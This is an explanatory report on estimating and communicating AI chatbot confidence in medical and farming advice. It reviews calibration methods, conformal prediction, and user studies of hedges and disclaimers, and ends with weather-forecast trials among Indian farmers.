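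When two local experts scored the same answer, they agreed more than 90% of the time on doses and application rates, but less often on timing or on whether to use organic or chemical methods. Reviewers can check a dose against a label, but competent agronomists may weigh a farmer's circumstances differently when judging timing and methods. This disagreement also makes calibration difficult, because "70% sure" has no clear meaning when experts would dispute whether the advice was right.

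The fine-tuned model was also weakest where advice depends most on circumstances. Its combined score for recall and precision averaged 61.1% on irrigation and 44.6% on when to harvest. For harvesting vegetables, the score was 22.7%.

### Four ways to obtain a confidence

An adviser that makes such errors could still be safe to use if it had lower confidence in its bad answers than in its good ones. Engineers can look for this difference in the model's internal probabilities, the confidence it reports, how often it gives the same answer when asked again, or its record on earlier cases.

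**Token probabilities.** A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and before each one it computes a probability for every token that could come next. In a multiple-choice test, its confidence is the probability of the letter it picks. For a longer answer, someone has to decide how to combine the token probabilities. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (Ren, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that wrongly diagnosed "anticholinergic toxicity", a kind of drug poisoning. The model was very unsure about the first token, "Ant", but the other four were highly predictable once that was written, so the average probability was 75%.

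For example, if the first of a name's five tokens has a probability of 10% and the other four have 95% each, the average is 78%, but the model has only about an 8% chance of writing the whole name. Multiplying the probabilities gives the 8%, but this method makes every long name look doubtful. Both methods measure how likely the model is to write certain words, which may differ from how likely the words are to be true. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) reports that token probabilities become less reliable when developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers, as they do with most chatbots.

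The operator can also ask the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100, which takes little extra computation and works with any chatbot. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a variant that uses the token probabilities of the rating to compute a weighted average. If the model is 60% likely to write a figure in the eighties and 40% likely to write one in the fifties, and 85 and 55 stand for those ranges, its confidence is 0.6 × 85 + 0.4 × 55, or 73%. The weakness of both versions is that the model judges its own mistakes.

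**Agreement among repeated answers.** Chatbots usually choose words partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. If an operator asks ten times and seven replies name the same disease, it can take 70% as the confidence. Software first has to group replies that mean the same thing, such as "flu" and "influenza". Ten replies also cost about ten times as much as one, which matters to a low-cost service. And a model can repeat the same mistake. Ren and colleagues point out that a patient who mentions only a fever might have flu, a cold or pneumonia, but a model trained on far more cases of flu may answer "flu" nearly every time.

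**Conformal prediction** produces a list of possible answers, called a prediction set, that contains the right one in a chosen share of cases. It requires earlier cases with known answers and a probability for each possible answer, usually calculated from token probabilities.

Suppose an agronomist has found the true cause of the spots in nine earlier photographs, and the operator wants its prediction sets to contain the true cause 80% of the time. The chatbot had given the nine true causes probabilities of 95%, 90%, 85%, 80%, 70%, 60%, 45%, 30% and 10%. If a new photograph is of the same kind, the probability the chatbot gives its true cause is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to tenth when added to this list. So there is an 80% chance that it will be at least 30%, the eighth figure on the list. The operator therefore includes in each prediction set every cause that the chatbot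 gives a probability of at least 30%.

For the new photograph, the chatbot assigns a probability of 55% to a fungus, 35% to a bacterium and 10% to a nutrient shortage. The prediction set is "fungus or bacterium". If the chatbot assigned 90% to the fungus for a clearer photograph, the set would contain only the fungus.

In general, if an operator accepts an error rate of α, the method guarantees that

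P(the set contains the right answer) ≥ 1 − α.

The guarantee holds however badly calibrated the chatbot's probabilities are, because a worse model produces larger sets. But it applies only on average across all cases, so it offers little to a farmer whose crop has a rare disease. If four in five photographs show common diseases and the sets include the correct disease for 95% of those, the sets can include it for only 20% of the rare diseases and still reach 80% overall.

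The set also shows only that a fungus is possible, not how likely it is, and she should spray only if the chance of one is above her action threshold. It cannot include a cause that the chatbot never considered. The method requires the new photographs to come from the same mix of fields, crops and diseases as the old ones.

### Does confidence track correctness on medical questions?

In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) applied conformal prediction to about 2,000 English multiple-choice questions from two medical collections, MedQA and AMBOSS. They used 30% of the questions to set the cut-off and the rest for testing, with a target of 90%. They could not include OpenAI's reasoning models because the company does not release their token probabilities.

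Larger prediction sets generally went with lower accuracy, so set size is some guide to a model's reliability. There were exceptions, such as one set-up in which GPT-4.1's sets grew when the researchers added an "abstain" option, even though its accuracy improved. The comparison is also between averages, which makes it weaker evidence that a model will produce larger sets on the particular questions it gets wrong.

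The researchers then removed the most informative clue from each question. Reviewers judged most of the removed clues essential, yet the prediction sets grew only slightly, so the models were nearly as sure as before. Adding the abstain option enlarged the sets much more, perhaps partly because it gave them one more answer to include. (Few models chose it when they should have: in a sample that people checked, they abstained in 5 of the 38 cases that called for it.)

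Ren and colleagues compared 27 confidence methods in a setting closer to a consultation. The model had to name a diagnosis without a list of options, first from a single exchange or sentence and then from 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the patient's information. Accuracy rose steadily as the model received more information. The table shows how closely confidence rose with it, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

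| Method | Model | DDXPlus (artificial consultations) | MediTOD (real consultations) | MedQA (exam cases) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | Llama 3.1 | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.99 |
| Share of repeated answers that agree | Llama 3.1 | 0.56 | 0.29 | 0.87 |
| Share of repeated answers that agree | GPT-4.1 | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.83 |
| Asking the model | Llama 3.1 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Asking the model | GPT-4.1 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

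All three methods look good on exam cases, but asking the model is the only one that still works well on real consultations. An operator that chose its method by exam results might therefore have picked token probabilities, which did poorly on consultations.

High correlations do not show that the confidence was calibrated. If a model's confidence rose evenly from 80% to 95% while its accuracy rose evenly from 20% to 60%, the correlation would be perfect, but the model would still be badly overconfident. Each figure in the table is also based on only six levels of information.

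A second test measured whether confidence was higher for right diagnoses than for wrong ones, and the methods ranked differently. Asking the model how confident it was worked best on the consultations but poorly on the exam cases, where agreement among repeated answers worked best. Another measure based on Llama's token probabilities did fairly well on the exam cases, where a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one about 77% of the time. On the artificial consultations the figure was 50%, no better than chance.

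Earlier comparisons also had conflicting results. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) describes one in which asking the model how confident it is beat using token probabilities, one in which token probabilities did better on less common questions, and one in which comparing repeated answers beat asking. It adds that the best method can depend on how researchers measure performance, even when the answers are identical. No method is reliable enough for operators to adopt without testing it on their own users' questions.

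Ren and colleagues attribute part of the problem to missing information. If a patient reports stomach pain and fever and the model diagnoses food poisoning, high confidence is not justified even if the diagnosis turns out to be right, because appendicitis or a urinary infection would also fit the description. They conclude that a confidence estimate must reflect how complete the information is as well as whether the answer is correct. Calibration already requires this if the test cases are as incomplete as real ones. Among 100 patients with that description, food poisoning would often be the wrong diagnosis, so a model that was 95% sure each time would be measurably overconfident. Tests based on exam questions don't reveal this problem because the questions supply the missing facts.

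MedConf, the researchers' own method, checks directly for missing information. The software finds a medical description of the suspected disease, lists its symptoms, and marks each one as present, missing or contradicted in what the patient has said. The model then uses this list to rate its confidence. For example, stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever partly fit appendicitis, but several decisive signs are missing, so the confidence is only 30%. MedConf did better than the other methods on all three collections. It also shows which facts are missing, so the chatbot can ask about them.

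### Why calibration may not carry over

Suppose 80% of the spotted leaves in a district have a fungus in the wet season and 30% in the dry season. A chatbot that gives every spotted leaf an 80% chance of fungus is perfectly calibrated in the wet season and overconfident by 50 percentage points in the dry season, even though the model and the photographs are no worse. Moving from Bihar to western Kenya, or from exam cases to the people who use a chatbot at night, also changes the mix of causes.

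*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors* reports results for a method that takes the most common of several answers and averages the confidence stated with it. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was about 18 percentage points on questions like those in the training data and about 31 on unfamiliar questions.

Conformal prediction has the same problem, because its guarantee assumes that new cases resemble the old ones. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) describes models that predict chronic kidney disease. Their sets of possible answers were supposed to contain the right one for 90% of patients, but in a different patient population they did so for only 22% to 25%. Two of the models still gave a single answer for nearly every patient, so they looked certain and were wrong about three-quarters of the time. In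 *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), a study of data from the COVID-19 pandemic, the models' sets contained the right answer 84% to nearly 100% of the time in validation, but 12% to 100% of the time in later use. Both studies used small statistical models, so the size of the drop may differ for chatbots, but the guarantee depends on the same assumption.

Machcha and colleagues tested only English questions, but many farmers ask in Hindi or Swahili. A confidence estimate from the language model alone also leaves out transcription and translation errors. If a farmer's "mushroom" has become "mosquito", the model's high confidence may be justified for its answer about mosquitoes.

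An operator with enough local cases can correct some of this. Temperature scaling makes all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme by a single factor, chosen to fit cases with known answers. It takes little computation and improves calibration, but *Multi-Agent Reasoning with Consistency Verification Improves Uncertainty Calibration in Medical MCQA* (2026) notes that it does not make the probabilities any better at separating the model's right answers from its wrong ones. The kidney study also suggests monitoring how often prediction sets contain the right answer, because a sudden fall is a sign that the operator's users have changed. Both methods require someone to establish the right answers for new cases. In farming, that means paying agronomists to check a fresh sample of questions in each region and season.

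### Confidence cannot reveal an omission

Suppose everything the chatbot tells the dizzy woman with the new blood pressure tablet is true, and it is right to be 95% sure of each statement, but it never tells her to seek help urgently if she faints.

None of the four methods would detect this omission. The missing sentence has no tokens, so it has no token probability. If the operator asks the model whether its answer is correct, it can truthfully say yes. If the model leaves out the warning every time, its repeated answers agree. A prediction set might list the possible causes of her dizziness, but not the steps missing from the advice. The woman cannot apply an action threshold either, because nobody has told her about the action.

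In Digital Green's study, the small model Llama 3 8B had the highest precision, 94.2%, without fine-tuning. If it had stated 94% confidence in each fact, it would have been almost perfectly calibrated. But its recall was 13.4%, so a farmer would have received little more than one of the nine facts she needed.

Models can also leave out more on some subjects than on others. *IatroBench* (2026) rates the harm from omissions in medical replies on a scale of 0 to 4. GPT-5.2 mostly scored 0 or 1 in the "Golden Hour" scenarios. It often scored higher in scenarios about harm reduction (making a risky activity safer for someone who will do it anyway), and in one of them it scored 4, while Claude Opus scored 1. A good average score is therefore weak evidence that a model's advice on a particular subject will be complete.

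To find what a reply omits, an operator needs something to compare it with, such as an expert's checklist or a second adviser's answer. MedConf uses a checklist only to find what the patient has not mentioned, so an operator would need another one to check the advice. Wu and colleagues tested the use of a second adviser by having one model review another's answer before it was sent. This raised the NOHARM score by 2.6 percentage points more than having a model review its own answer, probably because different models miss different things. The gain depended on having a strong model do the final review, and some combinations did worse than the best model alone.

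## What do people do when a medical chatbot says it is unsure?

An operator with a good estimate of its chatbot's confidence still has to communicate that estimate to users. A warning that only lowers their trust in the chatbot may lead them to reject right answers along with wrong ones, so a fall in trust is not evidence that the warning works.

### "I'm not sure, but..."

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of a hedge at the start of a reply. In September 2023 they gave 404 people in the United States eight yes-or-no medical questions that few could answer from memory or with a quick search. Three of the four groups saw replies from an invented "AI system A", which the researchers adapted from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing. Four of the eight replies were right, so anyone who always agreed with the system, or never did, would score 50%. All participants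 could search the web.

One group saw first-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", on half of the replies. Another group saw impersonal hedges, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The researchers chose which replies to hedge at random, so a hedge did not indicate whether the answer was wrong.

| Group | People | Agreed with the system | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
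| Replies without hedges | 104 | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| First-person hedges on half the replies | 92 | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| Impersonal hedges on half the replies | 94 | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI replies | 114 | 58.4% | 74.2% |

First-person hedges lowered agreement and raised accuracy. The changes with impersonal hedges were smaller and could be due to chance. (The last group never saw the replies, so its 58.4% shows how often people reach the same answers by themselves.)

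The hedges probably helped, even though they were random, because they made people check the replies. Distrust alone can't explain the improvement, since rejecting every reply would have scored 50%. In the first-person group, participants reported doing their own web search for 34% of the hedged replies and 23% of the others. People who had no AI replies searched for 93% of the questions and scored at least as well as any other group, in less time. That is unsurprising given that the system was wrong half the time, but it is weak evidence about whether a good chatbot is better than a search engine.

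### The cost of doubting right answers

A current chatbot should be right far more than half the time, which changes the net effect of hedging on users' accuracy. In an exploratory analysis, Kim and colleagues compared hedged and unhedged replies within each group. When the system was wrong, a first-person hedge raised participants' accuracy from 43.6% to 52.0%. When it was right, the hedge lowered their accuracy from 92.2% to 89.2%. Impersonal hedges had larger effects, raising accuracy from 32.8% to 48.0% when the system was wrong and lowering it from 94.8% to 83.1% when it was right.

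If these changes carried over to a chatbot that is right 90% of the time and still hedges at random, first-person hedges on 100 replies would prevent about 0.8 mistakes on the 10 wrong answers and cause 2.7 on the 90 right ones. They would do more harm than good unless following a wrong answer harmed the user over three times as much as rejecting a right one. For impersonal hedges, following a wrong answer would have to be about seven times as harmful. If all mistakes count equally, random first-person hedges cause more mistakes than they prevent once the chatbot is right more than about 74% of the time, and impersonal hedges do so above about 57%.

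The break-even points are rough because they are based on figures from small groups. But as an adviser improves, a larger share of its hedges has to fall on answers that are likely to be wrong. This requires confidence estimates that models do not yet produce reliably.

### Confidence for the answer, the step or the word

A medical reply usually makes several claims, and the model may be unsure of only one, but a hedge covers the whole reply. A more detailed hedge should help the reader find the uncertain claim. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested this in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* with 192 people in the United States, 48 in each of four groups. Nearly all had a degree, and none worked in medicine. They answered eight yes-or-no medical questions of the same type with help from GPT-4o mini, which was again right on four.

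One group saw no confidence information. Another saw a red bar showing how uncertain the model was about the whole reply. A third saw a diagram of the model's claim with arguments for and against it, each with its own score. The last group saw individual words shaded in red, darker where the model had been less certain.

| What the group saw | Agreed with the model | Answered correctly | How sure of own answer (1–5) |
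|---|---|---|---|
| No confidence information | 67.4% | 65.7% | 4.25 |
| One score for the whole reply | 65.7% | 61.7% | 4.09 |
| A score for each reasoning step | 66.9% | 64.6% | 3.96 |
| Shading on each word | 73.0% | 64.8% | 4.16 |

None of the displays improved accuracy, and the differences in that column could all be due to chance. Word shading made people agree with the model more often. The model was right on exactly half the questions, so people who agreed more without scoring higher must have accepted more wrong answers as well as more right ones.

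The step-by-step diagram left agreement unchanged, but participants who saw it opened the links less often than the group without confidence information (31.8% of cases, compared with 55.7%). They also searched the web less often (24.7%, compared with 34.2%). Villavicencio and colleagues suspect that participants studied the diagram instead of looking things up. If so, they replaced an outside check with one that was not independent, because the same model had written the answer, the arguments and the scores.

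The experiment does not prove that detail itself was to blame, because the three displays also looked quite different and the researchers computed their scores in different ways. For the shading they used token probabilities, which may be high even when a fluently worded claim is false. They also left the scores uncalibrated, as in many real products, and uncalibrated scores are often too high. Better scores might have helped. The paper's text is inconsistent with one of its tables on how people treated right and wrong replies separately, so its overall figures are more dependable.

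### When evidence looks better than it is

Detail may reassure people because it looks like the work a careful expert would show. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, whether the answers were right or wrong. Citing sources reduced overreliance. Contradictions within the wrong explanations also reduced it, apparently because readers noticed them.

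Citations can also mislead. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), doctors judged written dermatology cases with help from a system called CORA. They relied on recommendations with citations even when the recommendations were wrong and no source could really have supported them. The analysis of when doctors resisted the advice covers only 48 decisions, 23 with citations, and the study did not test a version of CORA without citations. Still, doctors are better placed than patients to notice that a reference does not fit.

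In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) studied 489,283 exchanges from two collections of real chatbot conversations. Of the replies that made a checkable claim or recommendation, 31.9% appealed to research, experts or some other outside authority, but only 1.33% contained a written-out web address that a reader could open to check the source. Some products show sources in other ways that the records may not have kept, so the real gap is probably smaller.

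### Numbers, labels, wording and sources compared

In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) compared several formats in an experiment with 5,151 adult chatbot users in the United States. In June 2025, they showed each participant a single screenshot of a question and a reply. The question was about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of labetalol, a blood pressure drug. Half of the designs gave a wrong answer. The wrong labetalol reply gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day, five times the correct dose.

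Some participants saw a label reading high or low confidence, in plain text or in a more prominent bubble. Others saw a percentage, either 85% or 30%, or icons for the sources, alone or with a sentence about how far the sources agreed. A control group saw only the answer. The confidence level did not depend on whether the answer was right.

People rated how accurate the chatbot's replies seemed on a five-point scale. High-confidence replies averaged 3.77 and low-confidence replies 3.62. Right and wrong answers had the same averages, 3.77 and 3.62, so expressing high confidence raised perceived accuracy as much as being correct did, and both effects were small. People trusted the chatbot slightly more when it stated its confidence as a plain label rather than a percentage, but the labels appeared on wrong answers as often as right ones, so the extra trust is not a reason to prefer labels.

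Participants trusted the medical replies less than the others, whichever confidence display came with them. Warren and colleagues suggest that confidence displays also have less effect on medical questions, although their test of perceived accuracy found no reliable difference between topics. Participants did not have to act on the replies, and someone about to take a tablet might consider a displayed "30%" more carefully than someone rating a screenshot.

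Once the researchers revealed whether the answer was right, the format no longer mattered. Trust fell by 1.4 points on average after a wrong answer, and it fell more when the chatbot had sounded confident than when it had sounded hesitant. Patients rarely learn so quickly that an answer was wrong, so they may keep trusting an overconfident adviser for a long time.

### What "85% confident" means to the reader

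Before the experiment, Warren and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users aged 16 to 29 about a medical exchange with confidence displays. All of them wanted to know how confident the chatbot was, but they disagreed about what a percentage meant. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the reply that was accurate, or how closely the reply followed its source. One assumed that high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked, so there was no need to check again. Several switched between meanings during their interview.

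These readings lead to different actions. A woman who takes 85% as the chance that the advice is right expects it to be wrong about one time in seven. If she thinks it means that 85% of the statements are accurate, she may follow the main recommendation and worry about the details. Farmers made a similar mistake about what a percentage measured when they took a 90% chance of rain as a forecast of heavy rain.

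Words avoid this problem and bring another, because people put different numbers on the same phrase. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) lists how often people relied on an answer that followed each of many openings:

| Opening | Relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
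| "I'm quite sure it's" | 92% |

The percentages are all multiples of four, so each phrase probably received about 25 judgements. With so few, the gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may be chance. The gap between "pretty sure" and "quite sure" is less likely to be. A chatbot that switches between those two phrases for variety could change what people do even when its confidence stays the same.

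An average also hides the differences between readers, which Warren and colleagues note are large for phrases such as "very confident". Suppose two patients should each follow a piece of advice only if it is at least 75% likely to be right. If one takes "fairly sure" to mean 60% and the other takes it to mean 85%, the first will reject the advice and the second will follow it, so one of them will act against her own interests.

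### A warning on every answer

Many chatbots print a line such as "AI can make mistakes" beneath the conversation. The line is true, but users can't learn from it which answers to doubt. Suppose 100 of a chatbot's 1,000 answers are wrong. If all 1,000 carry the warning, an answer with the warning has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the operator instead marks only 200 answers, including 80 of the wrong ones, a marked answer has a 40% chance of being wrong and an unmarked one 2.5%. A patient who needs to be 80% sure can then follow the unmarked answers and question the rest, whereas with the constant warning she can only follow all of them or none.

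A constant warning may still make people more careful in general. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* also describes a test in which 400 people solved logic problems and estimated quantities from pictures. A permanent disclaimer, highlighting uncertain words, and hinting at the answer instead of stating it each reduced overreliance in some versions of the task. But none of them generally improved appropriate reliance, and in some versions people became more confident after relying on the advice inappropriately.

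People also learn to overlook warnings they see repeatedly. *The Transparency Trap* (2026), an exploratory study of disclaimers in finance, medicine and AI-generated content, found signs that participants were overlooking standard disclaimers. Some who noticed the disclaimer on AI-generated content took it as a sign of honesty and trusted the system more. A few of Kim and colleagues' participants had similar thoughts about hedges, attributing them to a wish to seem thoughtful or avoid blame, but on average hedges did not raise trust in that experiment.

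Operators could instead explain the risks in detail. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compared this with the usual one-line disclaimer among 500 adults in the United States. The 384 people in the four explanation groups first read a series of cards, each describing a risk of language models, with a sample health conversation and a note on what was wrong with the reply. The cards covered either general risks or health-specific ones, and two of the groups also learned why language models make such errors. Everyone then viewed the same five conversations with ChatGPT, about diabetes, low mood, loneliness, arthritis and healthy eating.

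The cards lowered trust in chatbots for health information from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale, and cards about health lowered it most. Explaining how the errors arise made no reliable difference. The cards also did not make people surer about when to use a chatbot. The average was 3.97 with the disclaimer and 3.85 with the cards, a difference that could be due to chance.

The average was flat, but the cards affected people differently depending on how much they knew about language models. Among people who saw only the disclaimer, those who knew least trusted the models most and felt surest about when to use them. The cards brought the least informed closer to the better informed, which may be an improvement even though they felt less sure. Only people who already understood the technology became surer. Many participants wrote that they would now verify important information, but few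 specified what or how.

Zhou and colleagues did not test whether anyone made better decisions. People can feel sure about when to trust a chatbot and be wrong, so the results cannot show whether the cards improved appropriate reliance. Because every group saw the one-line disclaimer or something stronger, the experiment also does not show whether the disclaimer is better than no warning.

### Telling people what to check

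Participants who resolve to "verify important information" are being cautious, but they haven't been told what to check. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes software designed to give users specific things to check. It picks out and ranks the doubtful points in a long reply, explains what might be wrong with each, such as a confusion between two places, and suggests how to find out.

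In a test of U-Lens, 18 university students each reviewed one text with the tool and another with a label of low, medium or high support on each sentence. The texts were about people, historical events and science, not medicine. Students had five checks per text. They wasted an average of 1.75 checks on statements without errors when using the labels, but only 0.13 when using U-Lens. They also finished faster with U-Lens, in 22 minutes instead of 29.

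The students judged the statements they checked correctly 72.5% of the time with U-Lens and 62.5% of the time with the labels. With so few students, that difference could be due to chance. U-Lens helped them decide which statements to check, but the study does not establish that it helped them judge those statements correctly.

The design has a weakness that matters more in medicine. One student said he would never check for an error in a sentence that U-Lens had not marked. U-Lens cannot mark a warning about fainting that the chatbot left out, and a tidy list of doubtful points could make the rest of the reply look complete.

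### From paid participants to patients and farmers

In nearly all of these experiments, participants answered questions that were not their own. The Kim, Villavicencio and Zhou studies recruited workers with good records from online platforms that pay people for short tasks. These workers lived in the United States and read English, and Villavicencio and colleagues also required experience with language models. Participants did not have to be ill to take part, and they lost nothing if they answered wrongly.

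Illness could change the results in either direction. A frightened patient may check more carefully because the outcome matters to her, or she may be too tired to check and accept the first reassuring sentence. Records of real conversations help only a little. Biswas and Lin found that users questioned or disputed 28.7% of the replies that made a checkable claim or recommendation. Both reactions were more common when the reply was worded uncertainly, and the link was slightly stronger for requests for evidence than for disputes. But the conversations covered all kinds of topics, and the records do not show what people looked up elsewhere or whether they were right to object.

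The hedges in Kim and colleagues' experiment seem to have worked by sending people to a search engine, but most of the Kenyan farmers 60 Decibels interviewed knew of no good alternative to Farmer.Chat. A smallholder who cannot look anything up can only accept or reject the advice. Red shading and links also don't help someone who hears the reply over the telephone.

Two Indian studies looked at people more like these users, though neither tested expressions of uncertainty as Kim and colleagues did. In *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025), community health workers judged a chatbot's advice on ambiguous cases. They were much more likely to follow right advice than wrong advice, but still accepted 61.7% of the wrong answers. People with some health training, working in their own field, can evidently be about as easy to mislead as the American participants who saw unhedged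 replies, although the tasks were too different for a close comparison.

In *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (2026), people in urban India compared fictional chatbots. Some called a chatbot that advised rest "too passive" because they expected a consultation to end in a prescription. Patients with that expectation might take "I'm not sure" as a sign of a bad adviser and go to a more confident one, such as a shopkeeper who sells antibiotics. An experiment that measures only agreement with the chatbot would count their turning away from it as a success.

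An operator in Bihar or Nairobi can therefore learn very little from the sizes of the effects. The argument about constant warnings applies more widely because it rests on arithmetic rather than on how Americans behave. A warning on every answer cannot help users anywhere tell the good answers from the bad.

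## How should odds be explained to farmers?

Weather forecasters have tested uncertain advice on farmers far more thoroughly than chatbot operators have. Farmers in the forecast trials were deciding how much of their own land and money to commit, whereas participants in the medical chatbot experiments lost nothing by answering wrongly. The farmers also found out within days or weeks whether the rain had come, so researchers could see how they responded to the next forecast after one had been wrong.

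### One forecast, opposite decisions

In most of India, farmers without irrigation wait for the summer monsoon to plant their main crop. *Beliefs, forecasts, and investments* (Burlig, Jina and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a monsoon three weeks late cuts rice yields by 2% to 3.4% and cotton yields by 5.2% to 8.6%. A farmer who expects early rain therefore has reason to plant more land and more cotton.

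In May 2022, the team offered a monsoon forecast to farmers in 100 villages in the southern state of Telangana. It offered insurance that paid out if the monsoon came at least 15 days late to farmers in 50 other villages, and neither to farmers in another 100. About 1,240 households took part. The forecast came from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, and the team delivered it with ICRISAT, a crop research institute that local farmers know and trust.

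The interviewers explained the forecast to farmers using counts and dates instead of percentages. They said it had been within a week of the real start of the rains in 37 of the past 50 years, and correct in all of the last ten. For this year, they said the monsoon was "likely" to start between 11 and 19 June, a dry spell would probably follow, and continuous rain would come after 29 June. They also named each period by its *karte*, a division of the local calendar that lasts about two weeks.

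The interviewers gave each farmer ten beans to lay out across the kartes. Farmers first placed one bean for each of the past ten years to show when the monsoon had arrived, then moved the beans to show when they expected it this year. In villages offered the forecast, expectations were 26% closer to the real date than in villages with no offer, or roughly seven days away instead of ten. Farmers shifted their expectations only part of the way towards the forecast, which is sensible when it misses about one year in four.

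The forecast was for an average monsoon, so it was bad news for farmers who had expected early rain and good news for those who had expected late rain. The table compares each group with similar farmers who had no forecast. An asterisk marks a difference that could easily be due to chance.

| What the farmer had expected | Land planted | Spending on seed, labour and other inputs | Share growing a cash crop |
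|---|---|---|---|
| Early rain | −22% | −9%* | +2 points* |
| Rain at about the forecast time | −3%* | −4%* | +5 points* |
| Late rain | +21% | +31% | +17 points |

The evidence for the 21% rise in land is borderline, but the contrast between the first and last rows is strong.

Floods in early July then destroyed many crops. Farmers who had received good news had invested more in their fields, but their profits were no higher than those of similar farmers without the forecast. Among the 46% of farmers who reported no flood losses, those with good news harvested 57% more. Their profits were about $500 higher, but that estimate is very imprecise, and the team had not planned this comparison. Farmers with bad news earned about $400 less from farming, a bigger drop than their smaller plantings would explain. Some may have made up part of the loss through other businesses, but those estimates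 are also imprecise.

Across all the forecast villages, food consumption per person rose by 7%. The comparison group averaged $13.22 over 30 days, according to J-PAL's *The Impact of Long-Range Weather Forecasts for Farmers’ in India*, so the gain was a little under a dollar a month. An earlier version of the study, *Long-Range Forecasts as Climate Adaptation* (Burlig, Jina and colleagues, 2024), found that insured farmers also invested more, but mostly if they already expected early rain, and their overall welfare did not improve.

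The trial shows that people with little schooling (household heads averaged six years) will act on a forecast even when they know how often it has been wrong. It cannot show that a count works better than a percentage, because it compared only one wording with no forecast.

### After a false alarm

The Telangana forecast was correct, so farmers there never had to decide whether to trust a forecaster that had been wrong. *Weathering Climate Change* (Surendra, Cole and Harigaya, 2025) examines that decision among coffee growers in the neighbouring state of Karnataka.

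First, 1,212 farmers played games in which they used made-up rainfall forecasts to make decisions with real rewards. When forecast rain failed to arrive, farmers relied less on the next forecast and became less likely to choose the more accurate of two forecasts.

The researchers then followed a real service, run by the Coffee Board of India and the non-profit Precision Development (PxD), that telephoned more than 27,000 farmers with five-day rainfall forecasts. After a false alarm, farmers were 15% less likely to answer the next call. This happened both among farmers who heard only an amount of rain and among those who also heard how likely it was, so stating the odds did not prevent the loss of trust. The drop was larger among the farmers with the most to gain from a good forecast, namely those who disliked risk, had no working irrigation or grew a more weather-sensitive variety of coffee.

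Even a perfectly calibrated service will produce false alarms. A farmer who receives three separate forecasts of a 60% chance of rain has a 78% chance of seeing no rain after at least one of them.

Some loss of trust after a miss is reasonable if the farmer knows nothing else about the service. Suppose she thinks the service is equally likely to be good, with forecasts that are right 80% of the time, or poor, with forecasts that are right half the time. If the first forecast fails, the chance that the service is good falls from 50% to 29%. If three forecasts come true before the failure, the chance is still 62% afterward. Surendra and colleagues found a similar pattern in practice. A false alarm had a 36% smaller effect on farmers whose first forecasts had been accurate, which would turn a 15% drop into one of about 10%.

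An operator could exploit this by launching when the weather is easy to predict, but farmers would then begin with too much trust. It is more honest to give them the service's record before the first forecast. If a farmer has heard that the forecasts were right in 37 of the past 50 years, one miss lowers the success rate only from 74% to 73% (37 of 51). Nobody has tested whether farmers reason this way after a failure. In Telangana, trust in the forecast rose over the season and was no lower among farmers who were flooded in July. Apparently they did not blame the flood on a forecast about the start of the rains.

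In a random half of their experiment, Surendra and colleagues also gave villages that received probabilities extra calls on how to interpret them. The calls reduced the damage from a false alarm, but they lowered overall use by 3%, and farmers also answered fewer calls from the Coffee Board's ordinary advice service. The researchers suspect that people were tired of getting so many calls. A sentence of explanation inside the forecast call might avoid both declines.

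PxD's *Digital delivery of weather forecasts to millions of farmers* reports that farmers in the coffee service responded better to probabilities than to single figures. Its sample message gives a 60% chance of an inch or more of rain and a median of 1.3 inches, though the word "median" probably helps few listeners. Stating the amount of rain helps keep farmers from mistaking a "90% chance of rain" for a warning of heavy rain.

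### Correcting the odds before sending them

In 2025, India's agriculture ministry sent weekly monsoon forecasts to about 38 million farmers in 13 states. The Innovation Commission's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Empower Farmers with Weather Information* (2025) puts the cost of sending them at under half a cent per farmer and the whole programme at about 2.7 cents.

PxD led the work on the messages. Its *Scaling Insights* (2025) reports that farmers in a pilot the year before had asked for exact dates for the start of the monsoon, openness about past accuracy, and short, simple wording. The first two requests conflict, because forecasters cannot honestly name an exact date several weeks ahead. For 2025, PxD held focus groups and ran A/B tests, which compare versions of a message by sending each to a different group. PxD (2025) says it tested the messages over several rounds to make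 sure that farmers understood them and could act on them.

The focus groups also changed what the forecasters predicted. Farmers said they did not regard rain in April or May as the monsoon, even when it met the scientists' definition. Aitken and colleagues therefore counted only rains that came after the monsoon had officially reached Kerala, at India's southern tip. They also required that no ten-day dry spell follow within 30 days, because a dry spell soon after the first rains may kill new seedlings.

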